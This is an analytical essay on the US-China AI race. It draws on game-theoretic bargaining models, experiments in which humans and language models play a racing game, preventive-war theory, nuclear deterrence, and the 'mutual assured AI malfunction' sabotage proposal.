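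The temptation to play Unsafe just once may explain the first of these results. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% lowers the expected reward for a single Unsafe move by only 4 points, from 103 to 99. Fernández Domingos and Han added a third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other groups.

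The effect in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which the clearest pattern was imitation. In a model without interaction terms, players had more than twice the odds of playing Unsafe if their rival had just done so.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so trailing players were less careful. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed. In the simpler model without interactions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less safe.

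The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a gap between players. Every pair started level, and the players' own choices decided who got ahead. A player might lead because of earlier unsafe play, and the analysis cannot fully separate that habit from the effect of leading. An experimenter could solve this by giving randomly chosen players a head start. A setback also affected only the player who suffered it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a catastrophe that would hit both sides. It does suggest that carelessness spreads from one rival to the other, which would matter whether or not the race was close.

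### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-player game in August with seven language models and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Most of the models also behaved more uniformly than people.

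The effect of a model's position depended on the instructions. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that trailing players take more risks. When Pham and colleagues told it to act as an executive with a high appetite for risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly changed with its position (84% when leading and 87% when last).

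Such choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed with the wording, even when the rules stayed the same. The results are therefore no guide to how governments would behave, but they do show that an official who used a language model to simulate a race could get almost any level of caution by changing the model or prompt.

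### Does a lead buy time for safety?

McGuire's argument that a longer lead would give Washington time to regulate is supported by the 2016 model, in which a leader with a bigger lead is safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests another way to increase safety. Companies that promise to give away part of their winnings have less to gain from beating one another, which lowers the effective enmity and so raises safety at any given lead.

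A wider claim is that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats this as the central assumption of the case against regulation and traces it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that one side's clear superiority in power prevents conflict. Superior power may well deter a rival, but it does not protect a country from a failure of its own AI, so the claim depends on the leader using some of its advantage to prevent such a failure.

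Racing for a lead leaves more time for safety work only if the lead is longer than the time lost by racing. Suppose that without a race, a dangerous level of capability would be 36 months away. By racing, the leader reaches it in 24 months, with its rival six months behind. Even if the leader then spends all six months on safety, the world has had 30 months to prepare instead of 36. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would shorten the time for safety research in this way, draw resources away from it, and make cooperation between the United States and China harder.

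The best reply to this arithmetic is that the six months at the end might be worth more than the twelve lost earlier, because researchers could study the dangerous system itself instead of guessing about it. This works only if the leader recognises the dangerous level when it arrives and stops there, and if safety research produces results within months.

Gan's calibration gives a rough idea of how much a lead could reduce the risk of catastrophe. A twelve-month pause in which safety research continues cuts the chance from 75% to 40%. By the same formula, a five-month pause, about as long as China's lag behind the United States, would cut it to about 60%. A lead of that length would help, but far less than a rule that bound everyone. The leader could also use it only once, because the follower would have caught up by the end of the pause.

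Even when a country is months ahead, its best company may have a domestic rival only weeks behind. If Anthropic paused for five months because China was five months behind, OpenAI or Google would overtake it. A country can therefore use its lead to take more care only if the government slows all its leading companies together.

The United States had its best opportunity so far to slow down for safety after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when some experts still thought it led by years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and over 30,000 people signed its letter. No leading American company paused. In October the Biden administration ordered developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. This helped the government learn about the risks but did little to slow developers down.

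Companies have sometimes delayed a release for safety. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and it said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI was ahead of its rivals both times, so these are small examples of a leader taking time to be careful. But it delayed only the releases and kept developing stronger models. There is no clear public case of a leading AI developer halting its research until a rival had caught up, as the leader does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems in May 2024, when American models were still well ahead of Chinese ones.

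The heads of the leading companies have since said on what terms they would slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. In January, Hassabis and Amodei had said they wanted their competitors to stop as well, which a longer lead would not achieve.

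## How a narrowing gap affects bargaining and the risk of war

A narrower gap also affects what the United States and China can demand of each other, and whether either might use force before the balance shifts further. Political scientists treat these as a single problem, because the terms a state will accept in peace depend on what it expects to gain by fighting.

### Why states fight when a settlement would be cheaper

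War is expensive even for the winner. Two governments that foresaw the result could agree to it in advance and avoid the cost, so it is puzzling that they ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two states that have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

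Suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would inflict losses of *c*_A and *c*_B on the two sides, measured as shares of what is at stake. Both then prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. The width of this bargaining range equals their combined losses. A good chance of victory doesn't explain a war by itself, because a rival that expects to lose has reason to concede something first.

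Private information can stop rational governments from finding such a settlement. Each government knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and each has reason to hide them or bluff. If both states in the example were sure of winning, both would insist on at least $80 of the $100. Fearon cites the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were confident of victory and conceded little, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russian estimate, because Russia wouldn't have believed an unsupported claim and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. A government whose AI can break into its rival's networks faces a similar problem, since demonstrating that ability would show the rival which flaws to fix.

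A *commitment problem* can cause war even when both sides agree on their chances of winning. A state that expects to grow stronger would like to promise not to demand more later, but nobody could hold it to the promise. Its rival may then prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. The rival may do this even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly have promised otherwise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, since Berlin at first hoped that Russia would back down, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

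Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, such as world dominance through AGI. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even then there are agreements both sides prefer to war. They could in principle draw lots, with each side's odds the same as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might not honour the result, which is again a commitment problem.

### How large a shift makes war pay

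Suppose a leading state would win a war with probability 0.7 today, but only 0.5 once its rival has caught up. In Powell's model, the winner takes everything at stake from then on, and the fighting destroys a share *d* of it.

| | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected share if it fights now, 0.7 × (1 − *d*) | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Least the follower will accept after catching up, 0.5 × (1 − *d*) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
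| Most the leader can keep if it waits | 0.55 | 0.65 |

If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, the leader does better by fighting now. If war destroys three tenths, it does better by waiting. In general, fighting now pays if

shift × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

If the shift in power is 0.2, the left side is 0.18 when *d* is 0.1 and 0.14 when *d* is 0.3, and the break-even cost is a sixth of the stakes. Preventive action (force, sabotage or denial used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) is therefore worthwhile roughly when the shift in power exceeds the joint cost of conflict.

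This assumes a patient leader, for whom a few more good years cannot make up for a permanently worse position. A less patient leader could accept concessions instead of fighting. If it discounts the future by 5% a year and the follower concedes everything until the shift is over, the leader does better by waiting than by fighting a war with *d* = 0.1 if the shift takes at least about four years. A sudden shift is therefore more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

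The calculation also generously assumes that the leader gets everything that peace saves. At *d* = 0.3, the leader could get 0.35 by fighting after the shift, so it needs another 0.14 to match the 0.49 it could get by fighting now. Peace saves 0.30, so an even split would give the leader 0.15, which is just enough. In Fearon's version of the model, the stronger follower dictates terms and keeps the whole saving, so a patient leader would attack at either value of *d*. The leader's decision can therefore depend as much on how hard it expects its rival to bargain as on how strong the rival becomes.

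Two further assumptions of the bargaining model fit AI badly. Closing a five-month gap in AI models would change a state's probability of winning a war by 0.2 only if AI models largely decided wars. The bargaining model also assumes that victory removes the rival for good, whereas hacking or bombing some data centres would only delay it. The attacker would have to strike again or face the same shift later.

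Powell's condition limits how destructive a preventive war can be and still be worthwhile. Even a leader certain to win now and certain to lose later would gain nothing from a war that destroyed more than half of the stakes. A nuclear war between the United States and China would very likely destroy more than that. But the costs are relative to the stakes, so a government that expected to lose its independence might be less averse to the same war.

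### Rival predictions about parity

Scholars of international politics disagree about whether equal power makes war more or less likely. Balance-of-power theorists expect equality to restrain both sides, because neither can count on winning, while a much stronger state may be tempted to attack. A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued the opposite in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their power transition theory, a dominant state shapes the international order to suit itself, and weaker states that dislike the order can do little about it. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as powerful as the dominant state.

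Powell argued in "Stability and the Distribution of Power" (1996) that war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits matches its power, so neither equality nor inequality of power is dangerous in itself. He calls a state dissatisfied if it could expect more from fighting than it has now. At *d* = 0.1, a follower with an even chance of winning could expect 45% of the benefits from a war, so it would be dissatisfied with 30% but not with 50%.

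In "Information, Power, and War" (2003), William Reed instead links parity to private information, arguing that states are most uncertain about their relative power when they are nearly equal. The formula that Roussel and colleagues use for a country's chance of winning shows why this could matter. Suppose each side overrates its own position by half of σ, the formula's measure of uncertainty. At parity, both then put their own chances at 62%. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, each demands at least 56% of them, so no settlement can satisfy both. If the leader is really ahead by three times σ, it puts its chances at 97% and the follower puts its own at 8%. Their minimum demands total 94%, which leaves room for a deal.

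The table compares the four predictions about the risk of war.

| Follower's chance of winning | Follower's share of benefits | Balance of power | Power transition | Powell | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| 50% | 30% | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| 50% | 50% | Lower | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| 30% | 50% | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |

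When a follower has gained power faster than it has gained benefits, only balance-of-power theory predicts a low risk of war. Powell's theory and power transition theory make different predictions when the stronger state is the one with a reason to demand more.

The statistical evidence tends to contradict balance-of-power theory. Organski and Kugler found wars in five of the ten cases where one leading power was overtaking another, and in none of the ten where it wasn't. Stuart Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992), which covered pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, also found war more likely between states of similar strength.

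Five cases are very few, and they are not independent, since each world war involved several great powers. Larger studies usually measure power with an index that combines population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel output. On that index China passed the United States in the 1990s, although the two were not widely considered equals. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel showed in "Prediction, Proxies, and Power" (2019) that the ratio of two states' scores predicts who wins a dispute barely better than guessing. If the index measures power this poorly, studies that use it can't reliably estimate the effect of parity. None of the wars in the two earlier studies was between two nuclear-armed states, and none of this work measures AI. This research gives some reason to worry about a dissatisfied challenger that is catching up, but it doesn't estimate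 how much a closer AI race adds to the risk of war.

### A balance that nobody can count

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI makes misjudgment more likely. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and the available tests are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both may enter a war expecting to win. A country could also enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already broken into its networks. In a crisis, officials would have to judge all this quickly while coping with a flood of AI-generated information.

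The gap between the two countries' best models is hard to measure, which supports this argument. Even estimates of China's compute vary widely, although chips are easier to count than capability is to measure.

Sharing information would not fully solve the problem. Fearon argues that two perfectly rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement between them must come from private information. But he also thinks war is complex enough that real analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts. The July 2026 dispute over how far China trailed was largely of this kind, since the analysts relied mostly on public test results and their estimates still differed by months.

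But misjudgment leads to war only if the two sides, taken together, are too optimistic about their relative power. If two equal states each thought they were behind, both would ask for less than their power justified. Public statements in 2026 show little mutual optimism. President Trump insisted that the United States was ahead, and China Daily also put China slightly behind. Private assessments may differ, particularly those of hacking tools that neither government has shown the other.

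### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the theory of preventive war to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

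According to the passages quoted by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the risk depends on four things:

- the size and character of the expected shift in power
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or expect it to make extreme demands once it is stronger

The risk of war is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep these gains. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that government advisers who convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may prepare them for it, but may also make them more willing to attack.

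A narrow gap makes the case that RAND considers most likely harder to reach. If the follower is four to six months behind, a leader that built AGI would have only about that long to decide on an attack and carry it out before its monopoly ended. That deadline might put more pressure on the leader to act, but it would also leave less time to turn AGI into usable weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even the most brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. A slower shift in power gives both governments more time to bargain.

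An attack also faces practical obstacles. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He doubts that intelligence on the rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, and sees no obvious point at which to strike. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Nor would an attack eliminate models already published. Destroying Chinese data centres could slow the development of a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, but copies of the existing model are held around the world.

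In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This is weak evidence about a preventive strike on China or the United States, because the conflict had already begun and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* disagrees with RAND's low estimate. It applies Fearon's two causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues also allow that a government might risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The two estimates differ mostly over whether leaders will come to believe, in time to act, that such a large shift in power is coming.

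War seems more likely to start over Taiwan than through an attack on AI facilities alone. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. That would fit Fearon's reading of 1914, in which fear of decline made an existing dispute more dangerous but did not cause the war by itself.

### When the leader pulls away

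In the worked example, the leader is losing its advantage. But if AI sped up American AI research enough to widen the gap, China would be the country in decline and might be the one to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how Washington could prevent such an attack by reassuring other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

Patell and Guest see two main difficulties with relying on a country's promise not to attack a rival. The money or reputation staked on the promise may look trivial beside what the country could gain from overwhelming power, so even an aggressive government might make the promise and break it later. Intentions can also change, because a new president may have different goals and a sitting one may want more once more is possible. Patell and Guest doubt that public promises would be enough, since American voters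 might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. They therefore also consider measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible.

Uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Suppose the two countries are equal today, and Beijing thinks there is some chance that an American breakthrough will make the United States certain to win any later conflict. Under the same assumptions as before, a preventive war that destroys a tenth of the stakes is worthwhile for Beijing only if it puts that chance above 22%. If the war would destroy three tenths, the threshold rises to 86%. Washington can therefore reassure Beijing without convincing it completely, as long as Beijing's estimate stays below the threshold. The more destruction Beijing expects from a war, the higher that threshold is.

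Making AI harder to destroy would also help, because an attacker could hope to achieve less. The RAND paper that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of research. However, dispersed and hardened data centres are probably also harder to inspect, which would complicate any later agreement.

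### What each side can still trade

A follower that catches up can demand more without fighting. In the worked example with *d* = 0.1, any settlement that both sides prefer to war gives the follower between 27% and 37% of the stakes before the shift, and between 45% and 55% after it. This can happen even if the leader doesn't become weaker in absolute terms.

As the gap narrows, the leader also loses the ability to bargain by withholding something the follower cannot get elsewhere. If China is five months behind, an American offer of access to the best model gives it at most about five months of use before it expects to have an equivalent, and a threat to withhold access carries no more weight. Meanwhile, China gains bargaining power because its promise to slow down now matters to Washington. When Chinese models were years behind, that promise would have meant little. Now a Chinese laboratory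 could overtake an American industry that paused for half a year, so American companies can take a long pause without risking their lead only if China pauses too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation on limiting the spread of AGI. Parity gives each country a further reason to seek the other's agreement.

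Chips and the machines that make them will remain useful to the United States in negotiations for longer than access to models, because China is much further behind in producing them. But chips are also a source of power, and trading away a source of power can create its own commitment problem. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. The United States could have the same fear about chips, since China could use more compute to build better models and then demand further concessions.

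Powell's analysis suggests that states can reduce this risk by making concessions in small steps. Bargaining need not break down when a concession strengthens the other side, as long as each step changes the balance only slightly. Patient states are sure to fight only if a single step moves the odds by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, that threshold is 0.11. Governments can trade chips in small batches and stop if the other side breaks its word. They cannot transfer the weights of a frontier model this way, because the recipient gets them all at once and can copy them.

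Rented compute is easier to take back than chips because the owner can switch off access. That also makes it less valuable to the customer, who may lose it in the next dispute. Relying on American chips carries a similar but smaller risk, which may be part of why Beijing held up imports of H200s that Washington had approved. Offering chips will give American negotiators little leverage if China's leaders would rather wait for Huawei's.

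## Deterrence between states with similar AI

A state can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment. One speaker in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, says its "central pillar" is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A country with this capability can be far weaker than its rival in other ways and still be too dangerous to invade. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of Russia, which the United States cannot simply coerce despite being 15 times wealthier.

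### Could an AI lead undo nuclear deterrence?

If AI could take away a rival's second strike, a lead in AI would be worth more than any other military advantage. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead could do this by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's silos, submarines and mobile launchers almost at once, before the rival could launch its missiles on warning, and then intercept any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks this has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable.

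In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake that radar satellites can detect, and lasers in orbit could find even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would detect submarines only from time to time, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. The same radar could locate missile launchers on roads. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would intercept the surviving missiles. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack a rival's warning systems outright, but thinks AI might find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or delay them. More accurate missiles could also use much smaller warheads to destroy silos, which might cut the expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make a leader less reluctant to strike.

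The argument depends on how far AI would cut costs. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. The defender would gain the advantage if interceptors cost only $100,000, a hundredfold fall. However, Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall for military hardware in general, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

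Even a tenfold fall in the cost of an interceptor would be hard to achieve. At the two American launch companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and administration make up between half and about two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. To reach $1 million, AI would also have to remove roughly 70% to 80% of the remaining production costs. Pimpale gives a reason to expect some reduction in those costs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

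Fearon takes the opposite view in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks that a threatened country would have many countermeasures, even if it had no AGI of its own. It could build decoys and missiles that change course at random, or move its submarines into large lakes, where enemy vessels could not follow. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance. It could protect its command systems by isolating them further from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper. A successful attack on those systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

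The attacker also has to succeed against every target. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If the chance for each launcher were 99.9%, the chance of destroying all 100 would be 90%, but the defender could lower that to 82% by doubling the number of launchers. No attacker could be sure of these odds, because nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real opponent.

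Fearon's case is persuasive for a country that sees the danger coming and has time to respond. He accepts that AI might temporarily weaken a country's existing forces and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. Neither he nor Pimpale says how many months of lead an attacker would need, but the work involved suggests rough minimums.

| Route | Size of lead needed | How long it must last |
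|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | Enough to make satellites and drones cheaper than the rival's new hiding places and decoys | Years, while factories build and test the system |
| Missile defence | Enough to make interceptors at least ten times cheaper relative to missiles | Years of construction, and for as long afterwards as the rival can add missiles |
| Attacks on command systems | Enough to enter isolated networks through flaws the rival cannot find | Perhaps months to prepare, then until a physical strike has destroyed the weapons |

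A follower four to six months behind would have equally good AI engineers long before the leader finished a satellite network. Its own costs would fall too. If AI made both missiles and interceptors ten times cheaper, the interceptor would still cost ten times as much as the missile it stopped. Parity in models would protect the follower only if it also had enough compute and factories to use them in this way. A short lead matters most for attacks on command systems, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory.

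Governments may act on such fears years before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, leave less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states seem less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they have more confidence in their second strike. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points to one existing restraint, the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

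### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang are less confident that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with superintelligence. In 2025 they proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the proposal and answer its critics. It has four steps:

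1. Governments watch each other's most advanced AI projects. They spy on laboratories, most of which have "remarkably lax" security, and can locate the largest data centres by their size and heat.
2. They look for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own.
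3. A government that sees one under way in a rival country responds with sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If the project continues, it moves to harsher measures, up to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Because every government expects this response, none tries to win outright. The threat also gives them a reason to negotiate limits and let others verify them.

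The proposal assumes that a recursion would threaten other countries however it ended. If the leading country kept control of a superintelligence, it could develop weapons that nobody else could resist. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* uses the same reasoning to suggest that Washington might threaten Chinese data centres if Beijing were about to reach superintelligence, and that Beijing or Moscow might threaten American ones if the United States were.

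Despite its name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction because the sabotage would come before the rival had attacked anyone, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor knowing who carried out the sabotage. This makes it mainly a form of deterrence by denial, since a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

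### Visibility and the threshold for sabotage

MAIM requires governments to see what their rivals are doing. Data centres are easy to find, but observers can't tell from outside whether the computers are answering customers' questions or designing a more advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on AI companies in any case, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. Both points are fair, but a policy of sabotage gives officials another way to act on a mistake. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with growing paranoia.

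A government with good intelligence about a rival's AI project might still be unsure what to conclude from it. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current language models can lead to superintelligence. Those who doubt this could watch an American project closely and still not see it as a threat.

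The proposed threshold is also hard to locate. AI already helps with research at the leading companies, and its share of the work could rise gradually. A country could add a little compute or remove a little human supervision at a time, staying just below any point at which its rival might intervene. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that a recursion could instead take only days or weeks and be over before anyone can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would more likely take months or years. If it would be faster, they say, governments could agree on an earlier threshold with a wider margin of safety.

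They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Delaney compares this with Russian aircraft near NATO territory, whose pilots don't know exactly what would get them shot down but have reason to be careful. Vague thresholds can deter, but a laboratory might not know that it had crossed a rival's threshold until the sabotage began, whereas a pilot who has gone too far can turn round.

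Officials' beliefs about AGI would affect how soon they acted. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Two governments could therefore disagree widely about how urgent the same project is.

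### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Training a frontier model currently requires a lot of hardware in a few places, along with chips from a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a capable state could therefore delay a rival's project by months or years, and that the time and money needed to protect the project would also slow it down. A country could make its project harder to hit by moving data centres underground or spreading training across many sites. Delaney thinks a government might respond to sabotage this way, but notes that making these changes could give the other side time to catch up.

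A subtler attack could leave the computers intact. If China planted malicious code in an American model, or just claimed that it had, the United States might not trust the model with military work. Engineers may also be unable to tell whether a training run failed because of sabotage or their own mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible, but the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

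Delaney ranks possible measures by severity. Cyberattacks are followed by covert damage to cables and power lines, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes on data centres, and finally nuclear weapons, including ones detonated high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics over a wide area. Hendrycks and Khoja see gradual escalation as a way to communicate, because small attacks would show that a government was serious and leave time to negotiate. This works only if the other side interprets the attacks as warnings, and a government that considered its AI programme vital to its defence might see the first one as the start of a war.

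Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack. If governments believed this, each would be tempted to strike early and skip the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

### Deterrence as an alternative to racing

A threat of sabotage deters only if its target would lose more by racing than by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, provide a useful starting point by setting out the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume:

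| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Own country races | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would rather hold back together than race each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the same numbers can illustrate what sabotage would have to achieve.

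Suppose the rival is holding back, and any attempt to race meets successful sabotage with probability *q*. If sabotage leaves the racing country with a payoff of 1, racing is worth

4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*,

which is less than the 3 from holding back when *q* is above one third. But if sabotage merely stops the programme and leaves the country where restraint would have left it, with a payoff of 3, racing is worth 4 − *q*. That is more than 3 unless sabotage is certain to succeed, so the country might as well try.

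Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made essentially this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, arguing that a country that stops voluntarily also loses its programme. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. These added disadvantages can make deterrence work. But the more the threat relies on stronger measures, the greater the risk of war if deterrence fails.

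Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest even if many of its supporters' assumptions are right. It raises the risk of several catastrophes, including a loss of control over AI and a preventive war. It also makes the rival more likely to race, whereas deterrence and cooperation could make that less likely. They call it questionable whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they say only that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" would be a workable alternative. They mainly recommend seeking international cooperation.

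Doubt about whether the winner of an AI race could dominate weakens the case for racing, but it also gives a rival less reason to risk a war by sabotaging the leader.

### Does MAIM work better between equals?

Delaney estimates the probability of three conditions that must hold for sabotage to slow American AI. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%), China must be willing to take action that delays American development by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down (60%). Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25%.

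The first two steps are less likely when China is close behind. A close follower can hope to match an American breakthrough or steal the model before the United States turns its lead into lasting power. Mueller suggests in Kreps and colleagues' collection that Beijing might even be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of it. China would then want to spy on American laboratories but not damage them. If near-parity cut Delaney's first figure to 35% and left the others unchanged, the overall probability would fall to about 13%.

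A country far behind has more reason to sabotage a rival and less to lose if the rival responds in kind. Delaney thinks Russia may have a stronger motive than China because it cannot otherwise compete, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if sabotage no longer seemed possible. A clear leader can also protect its data centres better. An attack under MAIM is therefore most likely when one side is pulling away and least likely between near-equals, partly because near-equals need MAIM less.

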